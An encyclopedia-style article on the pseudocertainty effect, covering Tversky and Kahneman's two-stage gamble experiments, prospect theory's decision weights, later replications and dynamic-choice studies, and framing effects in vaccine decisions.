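# The pseudocertainty effect in multistage decisions

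## The 1981 experiment and the certainty effect behind it

People find certain outcomes especially attractive, and the pseudocertainty effect is their tendency to extend much of that attraction to an outcome that is certain only if an earlier, uncertain stage goes well. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the effect in 1981. Their main illustration is a two-stage gamble. In the first stage, there is a 75% chance that the game ends with the player winning nothing and a 25% chance that the player moves on to the second stage, which offers either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. The player has to choose between these before the first stage begins. Most people choose the sure $30, although they have only a 25% chance of receiving it. When people are offered the same odds in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, most choose the chance of $45.

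Expected utility theory is the usual standard for judging whether such choices are consistent. A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. Under the theory, a rational person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Utility need not increase in proportion to money. An 80% chance of $45 is worth $36 on average, but a person can prefer a sure $30 without violating the theory, since the extra $15 may mean less to them than the first $30. However, preferring the $30 under one description of the odds and the $45 under another description of the same odds does violate the theory.

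Economists long used expected utility to describe how people choose as well as to judge how they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) dates the first doubts about it as a description to the mid-20th century. The pseudocertainty effect comes from the experimental work that followed.

### Three versions of one choice

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave each of three problems (numbered 5, 6 and 7 in the paper) to a separate group of students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. They told every group that one participant in ten, picked at random beforehand, would play for real money. They settled the chance events by drawing a ball, in front of the participants, from a bag with a known proportion of winning balls, and paid the winners immediately.

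| Problem | The $30 option | The $45 option | Chose the $30 | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | certain | 80% chance | 78% | 77 |
| 6 | certain, if the player passes a 25% first stage | 80% chance, if the player passes the same stage | 74% | 85 |
| 7 | 25% chance | 20% chance | 42% | 81 |

In groups of this size chance alone could easily produce the four-point gap between Problems 5 and 6. The gap between Problems 6 and 7 is 32 points, about four standard errors, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it. (A later retelling by the same authors has the same people answering all three problems. The unequal group sizes fit the original account better, and Tversky and Kahneman (1980), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, an earlier version of the paper, also describe separate groups.)

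Problem 6 is equivalent to each of the other two, but for different reasons. Multiplying the probabilities of its two stages gives the same odds as Problem 7. The $30 option is certain to pay once the player passes the first stage, so its overall probability is .25 × 1 = .25. The $45 option pays with probability .25 × .80 = .20.

The choice in Problem 6 matters only if the game continues past the first stage, because a player whose game ends there gets nothing whichever option they picked. If it continues, the player faces the same choice as in Problem 5. Someone who prefers the sure $30 in Problem 5 therefore seems to have no reason to choose differently in Problem 6.

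Expected utility theory accepts both arguments, so it requires the same answer to all three problems. Write u for utility and set the utility of winning nothing at zero. A person takes the $30 in Problem 5 if

u(30) > .80 × u(45)

and in Problems 6 and 7 if

.25 × u(30) > .20 × u(45).

Dividing both sides of the second line by .25 gives the first, so no set of utilities can justify choosing the $30 in Problem 5 and the $45 in Problem 7. Anyone who makes both choices has to give up one of the two equivalences. People gave up the one between Problems 6 and 7. They treated the two-stage gamble in Problem 6 like the plain choice in Problem 5, even though it is mathematically identical to the choice in Problem 7.

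### The certainty effect and decision weights

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais had already described reversals like the switch between Problems 5 and 7. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) attributed them to the certainty effect, the tendency for cutting a probability by a constant factor to matter more when the outcome was certain than when it was probable. From Problem 5 to Problem 7, both probabilities fall to a quarter of what they were, from 1 to .25 for the $30 and from .80 to .20 for the $45, but the $30 loses more of its appeal because it started out certain.

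The common ratio effect is a switch in preference towards the riskier option when the probabilities of both options shrink by the same factor. The certainty effect is the case in which one option was certain to begin with.

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation is prospect theory, which aims to describe how people choose rather than how they should. It departs from expected utility theory in two ways that matter here. First, people value gains and losses, measured from a neutral reference point, rather than final wealth. Second, they multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, π(p), instead of its probability, p. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, credits the 1979 paper with explaining the common ratio effect by replacing probabilities with weights.

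An impossible event has a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1. For events in between, the weight is above the probability when the probability is low and below it when the probability is moderate or high. The weights reflect the idea that people respond most to changes in probability near 0% and 100%. Kahneman and Tversky's 1984 article *Choices, Values, and Frames* gives the example of a lottery ticket, which seems to gain more value when the chance of winning rises from 95% to 100% than when it rises from 30% to 35%.

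For the switch between Problems 5 and 7, one further property does the work. Take two probabilities in a fixed ratio, such as four to five. The ratio of their weights is closer to one when both probabilities are low than when both are high. In symbols, for probabilities p, q and r,

π(pq)/π(p) < π(pqr)/π(pr).

Put p = 1, q = .80 and r = .25, and the line becomes

π(.80)/π(1) < π(.20)/π(.25).

The left side contains the two probabilities in Problem 5 and the right side the two in Problem 7. Write v(30) and v(45) for the values of the prizes. A person prefers the sure $30 in Problem 5 if π(1)v(30) is greater than π(.80)v(45), which means that v(30)/v(45) is greater than π(.80)/π(1). The same person prefers the $45 in Problem 7 if π(.20)v(45) is greater than π(.25)v(30), which means that v(30)/v(45) is less than π(.20)/π(.25). Both hold together when

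π(.80)/π(1) < v(30)/v(45) < π(.20)/π(.25).

So the theory predicts a switch only for people who value the two prizes in a ratio that falls between the two ratios of weights. Someone who values the larger prize enough to take the gamble in Problem 5 will also take it in Problem 7. For a group, the theory predicts a shift in one direction, from the $30 towards the $45.

Later measurements give an idea of how wide the gap is. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums in three one-hour sessions, and fitted curves to each student's answers. In the median result the value of a gain x was x raised to the power 0.88, and the weights for gains followed

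π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

(The 1992 version of the theory handles gambles with several prizes differently, but with a single prize it comes to the same calculation.) The formula gives π(.80) ≈ .607, π(.25) ≈ .291 and π(.20) ≈ .261. The ratio of the values is (30/45)^0.88, or about .70. The condition for a switch becomes

0.61 < 0.70 < 0.90,

and it holds.

The $30 option has a higher overall value than the $45 option in Problem 5 (19.9 against 17.3) but a lower one in Problem 7 (5.8 against 7.4). The weights also show the certainty effect. When both probabilities fall to a quarter of their Problem 5 levels, the weight on the $30 shrinks by a factor of 3.4, and the weight on the $45 by a factor of only 2.3.

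With these weights, any exponent for the value curve between about 0.27 and 1.23 predicts the switch. That range includes 1, at which value rises in proportion to money, so the bend in the weights is enough on its own. The estimates come from people other than the 1981 participants, so the explanation works with typical numbers, but the estimates cannot establish how those participants made their choices.

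### Why weights alone are not enough

Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages in Problem 6, as expected utility theory would, gives a .25 chance of $30 and a .20 chance of $45, the same options as in Problem 7. The same weights then favour the $45 by 7.4 to 5.8, so the typical participant should have picked it, but 74% picked the $30. Decision weights explain why certainty is attractive, but they cannot by themselves explain why people treat an option that pays out a quarter of the time as certain.

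Prospect theory therefore needs an earlier step, in which people frame a choice by settling what the options, outcomes and chances are before they evaluate it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people frame Problem 6 by leaving out the first stage, which carries the same chance of winning nothing under both options. They then judge the options as if they had already reached the second stage. This conditional evaluation turns Problem 6 into Problem 5. Now π(1) multiplies the value of the $30 and π(.80) the value of the $45, so people prefer the $30. The idea grew out of what Kahneman and Tversky had called the isolation effect in their 1979 paper, the tendency to ignore what the options have in common.

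Tversky and Kahneman expected people to evaluate options conditionally when a problem meets two conditions. First, there is a state in which every option leads to the same outcome, such as failing to reach the second stage. Second, the stated probabilities of the other outcomes are conditional on that state not occurring. Problem 6 meets both conditions. Problem 7 also contains a 75% chance of winning nothing under either option, if the same draw decides both, but it fails the second condition. The 25% and 20% it states are overall chances, so there is no separate shared stage for people to ignore.

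Dropping the shared stage is a harmless shortcut for an expected utility maximiser, because Problems 5 and 7 have the same answer. But it can change the choice of someone whose decision weights are nonlinear and give extra weight to certainty. It then matters whether the person evaluates the $30 as certain or as a one-in-four chance, which depends on how the problem is worded.

### A violation of a more basic rule

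Tversky and Kahneman thought the pseudocertainty effect was more serious than the certainty effect. The certainty effect conflicts with the axioms of expected utility theory, but in their view pseudocertainty breaks "the more fundamental requirement that preferences should be independent of problem description." In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked the assumptions behind expected utility by how compelling they are as rules for a rational person. The lowest was cancellation, the rule that a choice should depend only on the states in which the options lead to different outcomes, and the highest was invariance, the rule that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice.

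The certainty effect violates only cancellation, and many theorists had responded by giving up that rule and building theories in which a person may reasonably value certainty for its own sake. Those theories can't explain pseudocertainty. Any theory that values options by their outcomes and overall probabilities must predict the same choice in Problems 6 and 7, however much weight it gives certainty, because the outcomes and probabilities are the same in both. People follow cancellation in Problem 6, where they drop the shared stage as the rule recommends, but they violate it when they move from Problem 5 to Problem 7, where the shared part is harder to see.

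The charge of inconsistency assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, the principle that a multistage gamble is worth the same as the one-stage gamble obtained by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Someone could reject this principle by arguing that the stages change what a person experiences.

Regret is the obvious possible explanation for the different choices in Problems 6 and 7. A player who gambles on the $45 in Problem 6, reaches the second stage and loses knows that choosing the $30 would have won it, whereas one who gambles and loses in Problem 7 cannot be sure of that. On this view, people who take the $30 in Problem 6 are sensibly protecting themselves from a disappointment they would not face in Problem 7.

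Tversky and Kahneman tested whether regret explained the effects by using versions of the problems that equalised the chances of regret. In the new Problem 7, a single draw from 100 numbered tickets decided both options, with numbers 1 to 25 winning the $30 and numbers 1 to 20 the $45. A player who chose the $45 and saw 23 drawn therefore knew that the other option would have won $30. In the new Problem 6, players rolled a die to decide whether the game was on and drew a ticket at the same time. The certainty and pseudocertainty effects were equally strong in these versions. Tversky and Kahneman gave no percentages for this check, which limits its value as evidence. The result counts against regret as the main cause, but they did not conclude that regret never matters.

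A person who notices the conflict could restore consistency by choosing the $45 option in Problem 6 or the $30 option in Problem 7. The results don't establish which answer should change, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that this is not obvious.

### The same people answering all three problems

Comparing separate groups can show that preferences shift on average, but not how many individuals contradict themselves. In a note to the 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported another study in which 205 people answered all three problems, in varying orders and without payment. Each problem had two options, so there were eight possible patterns of answers.

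| Problem 5 | Problem 6 | Problem 7 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $45 | 65 |
| $45 | $45 | $45 | 52 |
| $30 | $30 | $30 | 22 |
| $30 | $45 | $45 | 20 |
| $45 | $30 | $45 | 18 |
| $45 | $45 | $30 | 17 |
| $45 | $30 | $30 | 7 |
| $30 | $45 | $30 | 4 |

Adding up the rows, 54% chose the sure $30 in Problem 5, 55% chose the $30 in the two-stage Problem 6, and 24% chose it in Problem 7. These people took more risks than the paid groups had, but the drop from Problem 6 to Problem 7 was again about 30 points.

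If people had switched answers only through carelessness, roughly equal numbers should have switched in each direction. That happened between Problems 5 and 6, where 24 people switched from the $30 to the $45 and 25 switched the other way. Between Problems 6 and 7, however, 83 switched to the $45 and 21 switched to the $30. So adding a first stage changed some people's answers but pushed them in no particular direction, while collapsing the two stages into one pushed people strongly towards the $45.

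Conditional evaluation predicts that a person drawn to certainty will choose the $30 in Problems 5 and 6 and the $45 in Problem 7. This was the most common of the eight possible patterns. Although the effect is a strong tendency in the group as a whole, only about a third of the participants followed this pattern. Another 74 people, or 36%, gave the same answer in all three problems, and most of them chose the $45.

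### Not the same as the "Asian disease" problem

The 1981 paper is better known for another pair of problems, and some summaries confuse the two findings. In that pair, a disease is expected to kill 600 people and participants choose between two programmes. When the choice was between saving 200 people for sure and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the sure option. When the same programmes were described as 400 people dying for sure and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, only 22% did. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to a shift in the reference point. The first wording prompts people to count lives gained from the expected 600 deaths and the second to count lives lost, and people tend to avoid risks with gains and take them with losses.

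That is a framing of outcomes. The programme that saves 200 people saves them for certain, with no earlier stage that might go wrong, and both wordings state the same probabilities. Problems 6 and 7 have the same outcomes, winning $30 or $45, and differ only in how they describe the chances. In a different epidemic example from the same paper, the outcome that seemed certain was a loss of life, and conditional evaluation made people more eager to avoid it, so pseudocertainty is not a general preference for safe options.

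## Repeating the two-stage gamble

A test of pseudocertainty has to compare a two-stage choice with its one-step equivalent, as the 1981 experiment did with Problems 6 and 7. A comparison like the one between Problems 5 and 7 tests only the certainty effect. The largest later studies repeated a two-stage problem from 1979, two years before the effect was named.

### The forerunner

In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine playing a two-stage game with the same odds as Problem 6 but different prizes, a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds or an 80% chance of 4,000. At the time, 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical Israeli household. Of the 141 people who answered this question (Problem 10), 78% chose the sure 3,000. Problem 4 offered the same overall odds in one step, a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and only 35% of 95 people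 chose the 3,000.

Kahneman and Tversky saw this as a case of the isolation effect, but people can also ignore things other than a shared risk. In another pair of problems from the same paper, one group imagined receiving 1,000 pounds and then chose between another 500 for sure and a 50% chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84% of the first group took the sure option and 69% of the second took the gamble, apparently because they ignored the money they already had.

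Pseudocertainty is a narrower effect that arises when people set aside a risk and one of the remaining options is certain. If the second stage had offered a 90% chance of one prize or a 45% chance of a larger one, people might still have ignored the first stage, but neither option would have looked certain.

### The same problem in 19 countries

In July and August 2019, researchers gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, adjusting the sums to local incomes. The problems included both the two-stage game and its one-step counterpart, and everyone answered all of them online, in random order. In every country, people were significantly more likely to take the smaller prize in the two-stage game than in the one-step version, and the size of this gap did not vary significantly between countries. This direct test of pseudocertainty was much larger than the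 original, but the money was again imaginary, most of the countries were European, and two-thirds of the participants had a university education.

The effects in the study were generally smaller than in 1979. In the one-step problem, 51% took the 20% chance of 4,000, compared with 65% in 1979. The isolation effect therefore came from a majority for the sure prize in the two-stage game and an even split in the one-step version, rather than two opposite majorities.

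About a quarter of the participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers reported that this group went against the original majority on both problems. Taken literally, most of them chose the riskier option in the two-stage game and the safer option in the one-step version, which would reverse the isolation effect. That is hard to reconcile with the results by country. In the United States, 86% of participants came from the paid panel, yet the difference between the two problems was still in the original direction. The unpaid volunteers alone showed all the contrasts between problems that Kahneman and Tversky had relied on.

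*The Limited Value of Replicating Classic Patterns of Prospect Theory*, a comment on this replication, objects that such results cannot distinguish prospect theory from the many rival theories that predict the same choices. This objection is fair for the certainty effect but weaker for the two-stage game, where a rival theory would also need to explain how people interpret the stages.

### A less numerate sample

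In *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019) found less support for the effect. They recruited 1,633 US residents online and gave 346 of them all 16 problems and the rest one problem each. They also measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with a four-question test. They counted an effect as replicated if the majority switched sides between two problems, as it had in 1979. By that standard, the isolation effect for probabilities appeared only among people who answered all four questions correctly, although some of the certainty effects also appeared at lower numeracy.

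The percentages choosing the smaller prize look more like the original results than this verdict suggests:

| Study | 3,000 certain outright | 3,000 certain after a 25% first stage | 25% chance of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | 80% | 78% | 35% |
| Millroth and colleagues | 85% | 84% | 56% |

The sure prize in the two-stage game was at least as popular as in 1979, and there was still a gap of 28 points between that game and the one-step version. The main difference from 1979 is in the last column, where most of the Americans still chose the smaller prize. Millroth and colleagues suggest that less numerate people try to minimise the chance of the worst outcome. That rule favours the smaller prize in all three columns, because even in the one-step version the chance of winning nothing is 75% with the smaller prize and 80% with the larger one. People who follow the rule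 choose the "certain" option in the two-stage game, but they would choose it under any description, so they do not show pseudocertainty.

Requiring the majority to switch is a demanding standard, because prospect theory predicts the direction of the shift but not that it will cross 50%. Millroth and his co-authors acknowledge that different prizes could restore the reversal. The even split in the 19-country study would not count as a clear reversal under their standard either.

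Their evidence on numeracy is suggestive but thin at the top of the scale. Among the people who answered every problem, 28% of those with no correct answers on the numeracy test showed the isolation effect, compared with 40% to 44% of those with one to three correct answers and 75% of those with four. The trend is statistically significant, but the last group contained only eight people. Another 29 people with top scores saw just one problem each, so the finding that the majority switched in this group rests on about ten answers to each problem. (There is also a discrepancy in the paper: a note to one table gives 75% as the chance of passing the first stage, where the text gives 25%. If participants saw the higher figure, the two problems were not equivalent.)

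The 19-country team replied that the disagreement was mostly illusory, since both studies had found weaker versions of the same patterns. They added that nearly three-quarters of the American sample had low numeracy, while their own participants were better educated and so probably more numerate. But they had not measured their participants' numeracy, so this explanation is a guess.

### Where preferences change

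Suppose someone takes the sure $30 in Problem 5 and the chance of $45 in Problem 7. Economists have broken the path between those problems into smaller steps to find out where the preference changes. Each step keeps the prizes and the odds in the second stage the same, and a principle of rational choice says that it should make no difference:

1. The person passes the 25% first stage and then chooses. Separability requires the same choice as in Problem 5, because the outcomes that the person has escaped no longer matter.
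2. The person commits to an option before the first stage, as in Problem 6. Timing independence requires the commitment to match the choice the person would make after passing.
3. The person chooses between two complete gambles, each with both stages written out. Frame independence requires the same choice, because only the layout has changed.
4. The person chooses between one-step gambles with the multiplied-out odds, as in Problem 7. The reduction of compound lotteries requires the same choice again.

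If people evaluate Problem 6 conditionally, their preferences should survive the first two steps and change somewhere in the last two.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of this kind with real money. They designed the payments so that the experiment did not presuppose any of the principles. In the 1981 experiment, by contrast, only one participant in ten played for real, so even the "certain" $30 in Problem 5 depended on an earlier draw, and the design relied on participants ignoring it. Participants in the 1998 experiment violated timing independence. They chose differently depending on whether they decided before or after the first stage, although the 1981 account predicts no difference.

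Surviving an earlier risk does not seem to change how people choose afterwards. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) offered students a sure £8 or an 80% chance of £14. Some chose straight away. Others first had to survive either one risk or a series of six, with an overall 25% chance of getting through in both cases. Among the 48 students who chose straight away, 56% took the gamble, compared with 48% of the 50 who survived one risk and 52% of the 46 who survived six. These differences are not statistically significant, but a real difference of ten percentage points or more could go undetected in groups this small.

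The result counts against the economist Mark Machina's 1989 proposal that people who show the common ratio effect would look back at the whole game and take more risks after surviving its first stage. By the time these students chose, the £8 really was certain, so the result does not test pseudocertainty.

Together, the 1998 and 2010 experiments are hard to reconcile with the original one. If people who have passed the first stage choose as they would if there had been no first stage, but choose differently when they commit beforehand, their answers to Problems 5 and 6 should differ, yet in 1981 they were almost the same.

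Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, also found that timing matters, but measured how much people would pay to play rather than what they would choose. They had 40 students bid in auctions for games that resembled the two-stage gamble. In one set, players had a 30% chance of getting past the first stage, which led to a choice between a sure £4 and an 80% chance of £12. The average bid was £4.51 when players could choose after the first stage, £2.42 when they had to commit beforehand, and £3.92 when they chose between the equivalent one-step gambles. The average bids followed the same order in the other two sets.

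These students clearly disliked committing in advance. But as Hey and Paradiso recognised, a person can dislike committing and still pick the same option, so the bids do not show whether a conditionally certain prize has extra appeal. The bids were also suspiciously high. The better option in the game with the £12 prize was worth only £2.88 on average, and in another set students bid £7.77 for a game worth at most £2.40 on average.

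### Multiplying probabilities or merging outcomes

The 1981 account places the change between Problems 6 and 7, where reduction is one of the principles involved. Nebout and Dubois, in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the same people several multistage problems with different probabilities and prizes. They found that the level of the probabilities is an important factor in violations of reduction and also affects dynamic consistency, which means following one's original plan. A result from a 25% first stage may therefore not hold for a 90% or a 1% first stage.

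Schmidt and Seidl (2014), in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, make a more direct challenge. People in their experiment respected reduction. They also respected compound independence, the principle that putting two gambles behind the same first stage should not change which one a person prefers. But they systematically violated coalescing, the principle that it makes no difference whether a description lists two routes to the same outcome separately or combines them.

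This matters for the two-stage gamble because moving from Problem 6 to Problem 7 involves both multiplying probabilities and merging branches. The $45 option in Problem 6 has three branches: a 75% chance of winning nothing in the first stage, a 5% chance of reaching the second stage and winning nothing there, and a 20% chance of winning $45. Problem 7 merges the first two into an 80% chance of nothing. The $30 option has only one branch that wins nothing, so merging doesn't change it. A person who gives extra weight to each separately listed way of losing would avoid the $45 option in Problem 6 and might accept it in Problem 7, without ignoring the first stage.

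Conditional evaluation and this alternative predict the same answers to the original problems. An experiment could distinguish them by offering Problem 7 as a single draw but listing the 75% and 5% chances of nothing separately. If most people then went back to choosing the sure-looking $30, the effect would not require stages.

How people experience the risk may also matter. Cubitt and Sugden (2001) designed the experiment in *Dynamic decision-making under uncertainty* to produce more of the hope, fear and disappointment of real risk-taking than earlier studies had. They used accumulator gambles, in which the winnings from one bet become the stake for the next. Their results conflicted with the standard theory of dynamic choice, but also cast doubt on how far the effects in earlier experiments generalise.

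### How secure is the common ratio effect?

In hypothetical questions after their 2010 experiment, Cubitt and colleagues found a very large common ratio effect, the broader pattern that includes the certainty effect. When offered a sure £18 or a 75% chance of £30, 46% of participants chose the sure £18. When both chances were cut to a fifth, to 20% and 15%, only 12% chose the 20% chance of £18. A second pair of questions produced almost the same drop. In reviewing earlier work, Millroth and colleagues noted that university students often show the certainty effect but a group of politicians did not, and that the effect weakens when people do not see the probabilities as explicit numbers.

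Mistakes could produce part of the effect. Dividing both probabilities by five also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by five, and people probably make more mistakes when two options are close in value. A large majority for the sure prize would then shrink towards a 50-50 split even if nobody gave certainty any extra weight.

If everyone maximises expected utility, makes more mistakes when the options are closer, and never chooses the worse option more than half the time, the share choosing the smaller prize can fall by half at most when the probabilities shrink. This is because people who prefer the smaller prize still choose it at least half the time, and people who prefer the larger prize choose the smaller one by mistake at least as often as before. The falls from 78% to 42% in the 1981 experiment and from 85% to 56% in the American sample are within that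 limit. The fall from 46% to 12% is far outside it, so mistakes of this kind cannot account for the whole common ratio effect.

Mistakes in choosing could contribute to the gap between the two-stage game and its one-step version. Someone who ignores the first stage sees a large difference between the options and seldom picks the one they like less, but in the one-step version the difference looks much smaller and they make more mistakes. If they slightly prefer the option with the smaller prize, they will choose it more often in the two-stage game even if certainty has no special appeal for them. A gap between the two versions is therefore stronger evidence that people ignore the first stage than that they overvalue certainty.

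## Vaccines described as fully effective against part of a disease

Many people have to decide whether to get a vaccine that works against some strains of a disease but not others. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, reported an experiment with an imaginary vaccine of this kind. They were testing Tversky and Kahneman's conjecture about insurance that full protection against some risks appeals to people more than an equal reduction in their overall risk.

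College students received one of two questionnaires. Half read about a disease that would strike 20% of the population and a vaccine that would protect half of the people who took it. The other half read that the disease had two equally likely and mutually exclusive strains, each of which would strike 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. The students then rated how likely they would be to get vaccinated. Of those who read the first description, 40% indicated that they would, compared with 57% of those who read the second.

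The vaccine is equally good in both cases. Without it, a person has a 20% chance of falling ill. With it, the risk under the first description is

.20 × .50 = .10,

and under the second it is

(.10 × 0) + (.10 × 1) = .10,

where the first term is the strain that the vaccine stops and the second is the strain that it doesn't.

### The strain as a first stage

The second description has the same structure as the two-stage gamble in Problem 6, as a list of everything that can happen to one person makes clear:

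| What the person would catch without a vaccine | Chance | If unvaccinated | If vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | healthy | healthy |
| The strain the vaccine does not cover | 10% | ill | ill |
| The strain the vaccine covers | 10% | ill | healthy |

Vaccination makes no difference in the first two rows, just as the choice of prize makes no difference to a player whose game ends at the first stage. Only the third row matters to the decision, and there the vaccine is certain to work. Half of the people who would otherwise fall ill would catch the covered strain, so the vaccine's overall effectiveness is .50 × 1 = .50, the same as in the first description. The table also fits the first description if its last two rows are relabeled "the disease, in someone the vaccine fails to protect" and "the disease, in someone the vaccine protects".

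The "first stage" here is defined by cause rather than time, because no draw takes place before the vaccine can work. Tversky and Kahneman had already noted in 1980 that either kind of stage could produce pseudocertainty. In one of their examples, an epidemic threatened lives only if a particular virus carried the disease. There was a 10% chance that it did, and they stated the results of each programme on the assumption that it did.

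Decision weights show how large the difference could be. A student who thinks about the disease as a whole sees the risk fall from 20% to 10%. One who thinks only about the covered strain sees a risk fall from 10% to zero. With the weighting formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, the two reductions are worth

π(.20) − π(.10) ≈ .261 − .186 = .075

and

π(.10) − π(0) ≈ .186 − 0 = .186.

Eliminating the smaller risk therefore counts for about two and a half times as much as halving the larger one. These weights come from gambles to win money, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how people think about illness.

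Slovic and colleagues described the result as a contrast between reducing a risk and eliminating it, and agreed with Tversky and Kahneman that this distinction is hard to justify as a basis for choice. Choosing on that basis could be reasonable in real life, where people sometimes learn which strain is going around. People fully protected against that strain can then stop taking precautions, which they could not do with a vaccine that works half the time. But the students could not expect to learn which strain they faced.

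The experiment is limited as evidence because the students were stating intentions about an imaginary disease, and Slovic and colleagues did not give the group sizes in their 1985 account. A gap of 17 points would be statistically significant with about 70 students in each group. The students also judged one vaccine on its own, while the participants in the 1981 experiment chose between two options. In a 1982 chapter, *Response Mode, Framing, and Information-Processing Effects in Risk Assessment*, the same researchers argued that judging a single option and choosing among several involve different mental processes, so people's judgements and choices often conflict. The vaccine result therefore extends the effect to a new kind of response as well as a new subject.

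### Certainty or the number 100%?

"Complete protection" means 100% protection, and people may simply like that number. In *100% of anything looks good*, a master's thesis supervised by the psychologist Gretchen Chapman, Li (2008) proposed that people give extra weight to 100% in any decision involving percentages, whether the figure is a probability, a share of a population or part of a larger set.

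In Li's first experiment, 470 people considered two vaccines against viral infections that cause cancer. One was 100% effective against the infections responsible for 70% of cases. The other was 70% effective against the infections responsible for all cases. Both would prevent 70% of cases, but people preferred the first. (The figures are realistic. The first vaccines against human papillomavirus, or HPV, targeted the two types of the virus that cause about 70% of cervical cancers.)

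Conditional evaluation predicts this result. With the first vaccine, a person has a 70% chance of facing an infection that it covers, and protection is then certain. The second vaccine covers every infection but gives only 70% protection. When people ignore the question of which infections are covered, the first vaccine looks perfect, while the second looks no better than before.

The simplest form of the 100% account has more trouble here. Both descriptions contain the number 100%, so if people liked it equally wherever it appeared, they would have no reason to prefer either vaccine. A later version of the account treats 100% as a reference point that matters most where nothing can exceed it. Effectiveness cannot exceed 100%, but the range of targets is more open-ended because a vaccine could always cover more diseases, so 100% should have less appeal when it describes targets.

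Li's second experiment, with 129 people, compared these two vaccines with others that were less than 100% effective against less than 100% of targets. Overall protection was again the same, but people preferred both vaccines with "100%" in their description. This is the main evidence that people are attracted to the number itself, apart from any certainty, because the vaccine that was 70% effective against all targets offered no certainty at any stage.

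Li also found that describing a broader range of targets did not change people's preference for a vaccine that was fully effective against some of them. This fits conditional evaluation, since someone who has set the first stage aside should not care much how likely it was. It is also consistent with the 100% account, because the vaccine was still 100% effective against something. As Li observed, almost anything can be described as 100% of something.

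A later experiment tested the idea with coffee discounts. People preferred a 100% discount on one cup every ten days to smaller discounts that came more often. For someone who buys a cup a day, a free cup every ten days saves as much as 10% off every cup. The preference disappeared when the savings came as points instead of percentages. No option involved risk, so pseudocertainty cannot explain the result. However, a 100% discount also makes the coffee free, and people may like free things for reasons unrelated to percentages. The experiment makes a general attraction to 100% more plausible but does not establish that it affects choices about vaccines.

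### A test with five vaccines

The two explanations disagree most clearly about vaccines that cover everything imperfectly. In a conference poster from 2019, Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, in *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect*, reported three studies of the question, which apparently never appeared as a full article. Participants read what the main US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had written about a virus that can cause cancer, and rated how likely they would be to get vaccinated. In the first study, 227 college students rated five vaccines with almost identical overall protection:

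| Effectiveness | Share of viruses covered | Overall protection | Decision weight of the effectiveness alone | Extra appeal under the 100% account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70.0% | 1.00 | yes |
| 95% | 74% | 70.3% | .79 | no |
| 85% | 82% | 69.7% | .65 | no |
| 74% | 95% | 70.3% | .56 | no |
| 70% | 100% | 70.0% | .53 | yes, perhaps less |

The third column is the product of the first two. Someone who multiplies the percentages has almost no reason to prefer one vaccine to another. If they instead evaluate the vaccines conditionally, they look only at effectiveness and ignore the share of viruses covered, so their ratings should fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. The fourth column uses the 1992 formula to estimate how steep that fall is. The biggest drop is at the top, where effectiveness falls by five percentage points and the weight falls by a fifth.

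Under the 100% account, the first and last vaccines should both do better than the three in between. The last vaccine is therefore the best test between the accounts, because it should rank lowest if people evaluate the vaccines conditionally and near the top if they are attracted to 100% wherever they see it.

Silverstein and colleagues found no evidence of a 100% effect separate from pseudocertainty, which conflicts with Li's second experiment. Their first study had more participants (227 against 129), but failing to find an effect does not prove that it is absent, and the poster gives too little detail to resolve the conflict. People do seem to favour full effectiveness against part of a disease, but the extra appeal of covering 100% of targets is doubtful.

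People could also rank the vaccines in this order without a preference for certainty. They might think that how well a vaccine works matters more than how much it covers. Each percentage point of effectiveness would then add about as much to their preference between 85% and 95% as between 95% and 100%. Only an unusually large jump between 95% and 100% would suggest a preference for certainty. The students in the 1985 experiment saw a vaccine that was either half or completely effective, with nothing in between, so their answers cannot distinguish the two explanations.

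Preferring a fully effective vaccine does no harm when the vaccines offer equal overall protection, as they did in these experiments, but it can be harmful when their protection differs. Someone who ignores coverage would choose a vaccine that is 100% effective against 55% of viruses over one that is 70% effective against all of them, giving up 15 percentage points of protection.

### Numeracy and two ways to reduce the effect

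Silverstein and colleagues found mixed support for their prediction that people who are good with numbers would recognize that the two descriptions are equivalent. Only one multiplication is needed to show that 100% of 70% is the same as 70% of 100%, yet in one comparison the effect was no smaller among highly numerate participants than among the others. Similarly, Millroth and colleagues found that people with top numeracy scores were, if anything, more likely to treat the two-stage gamble and its one-step version differently.

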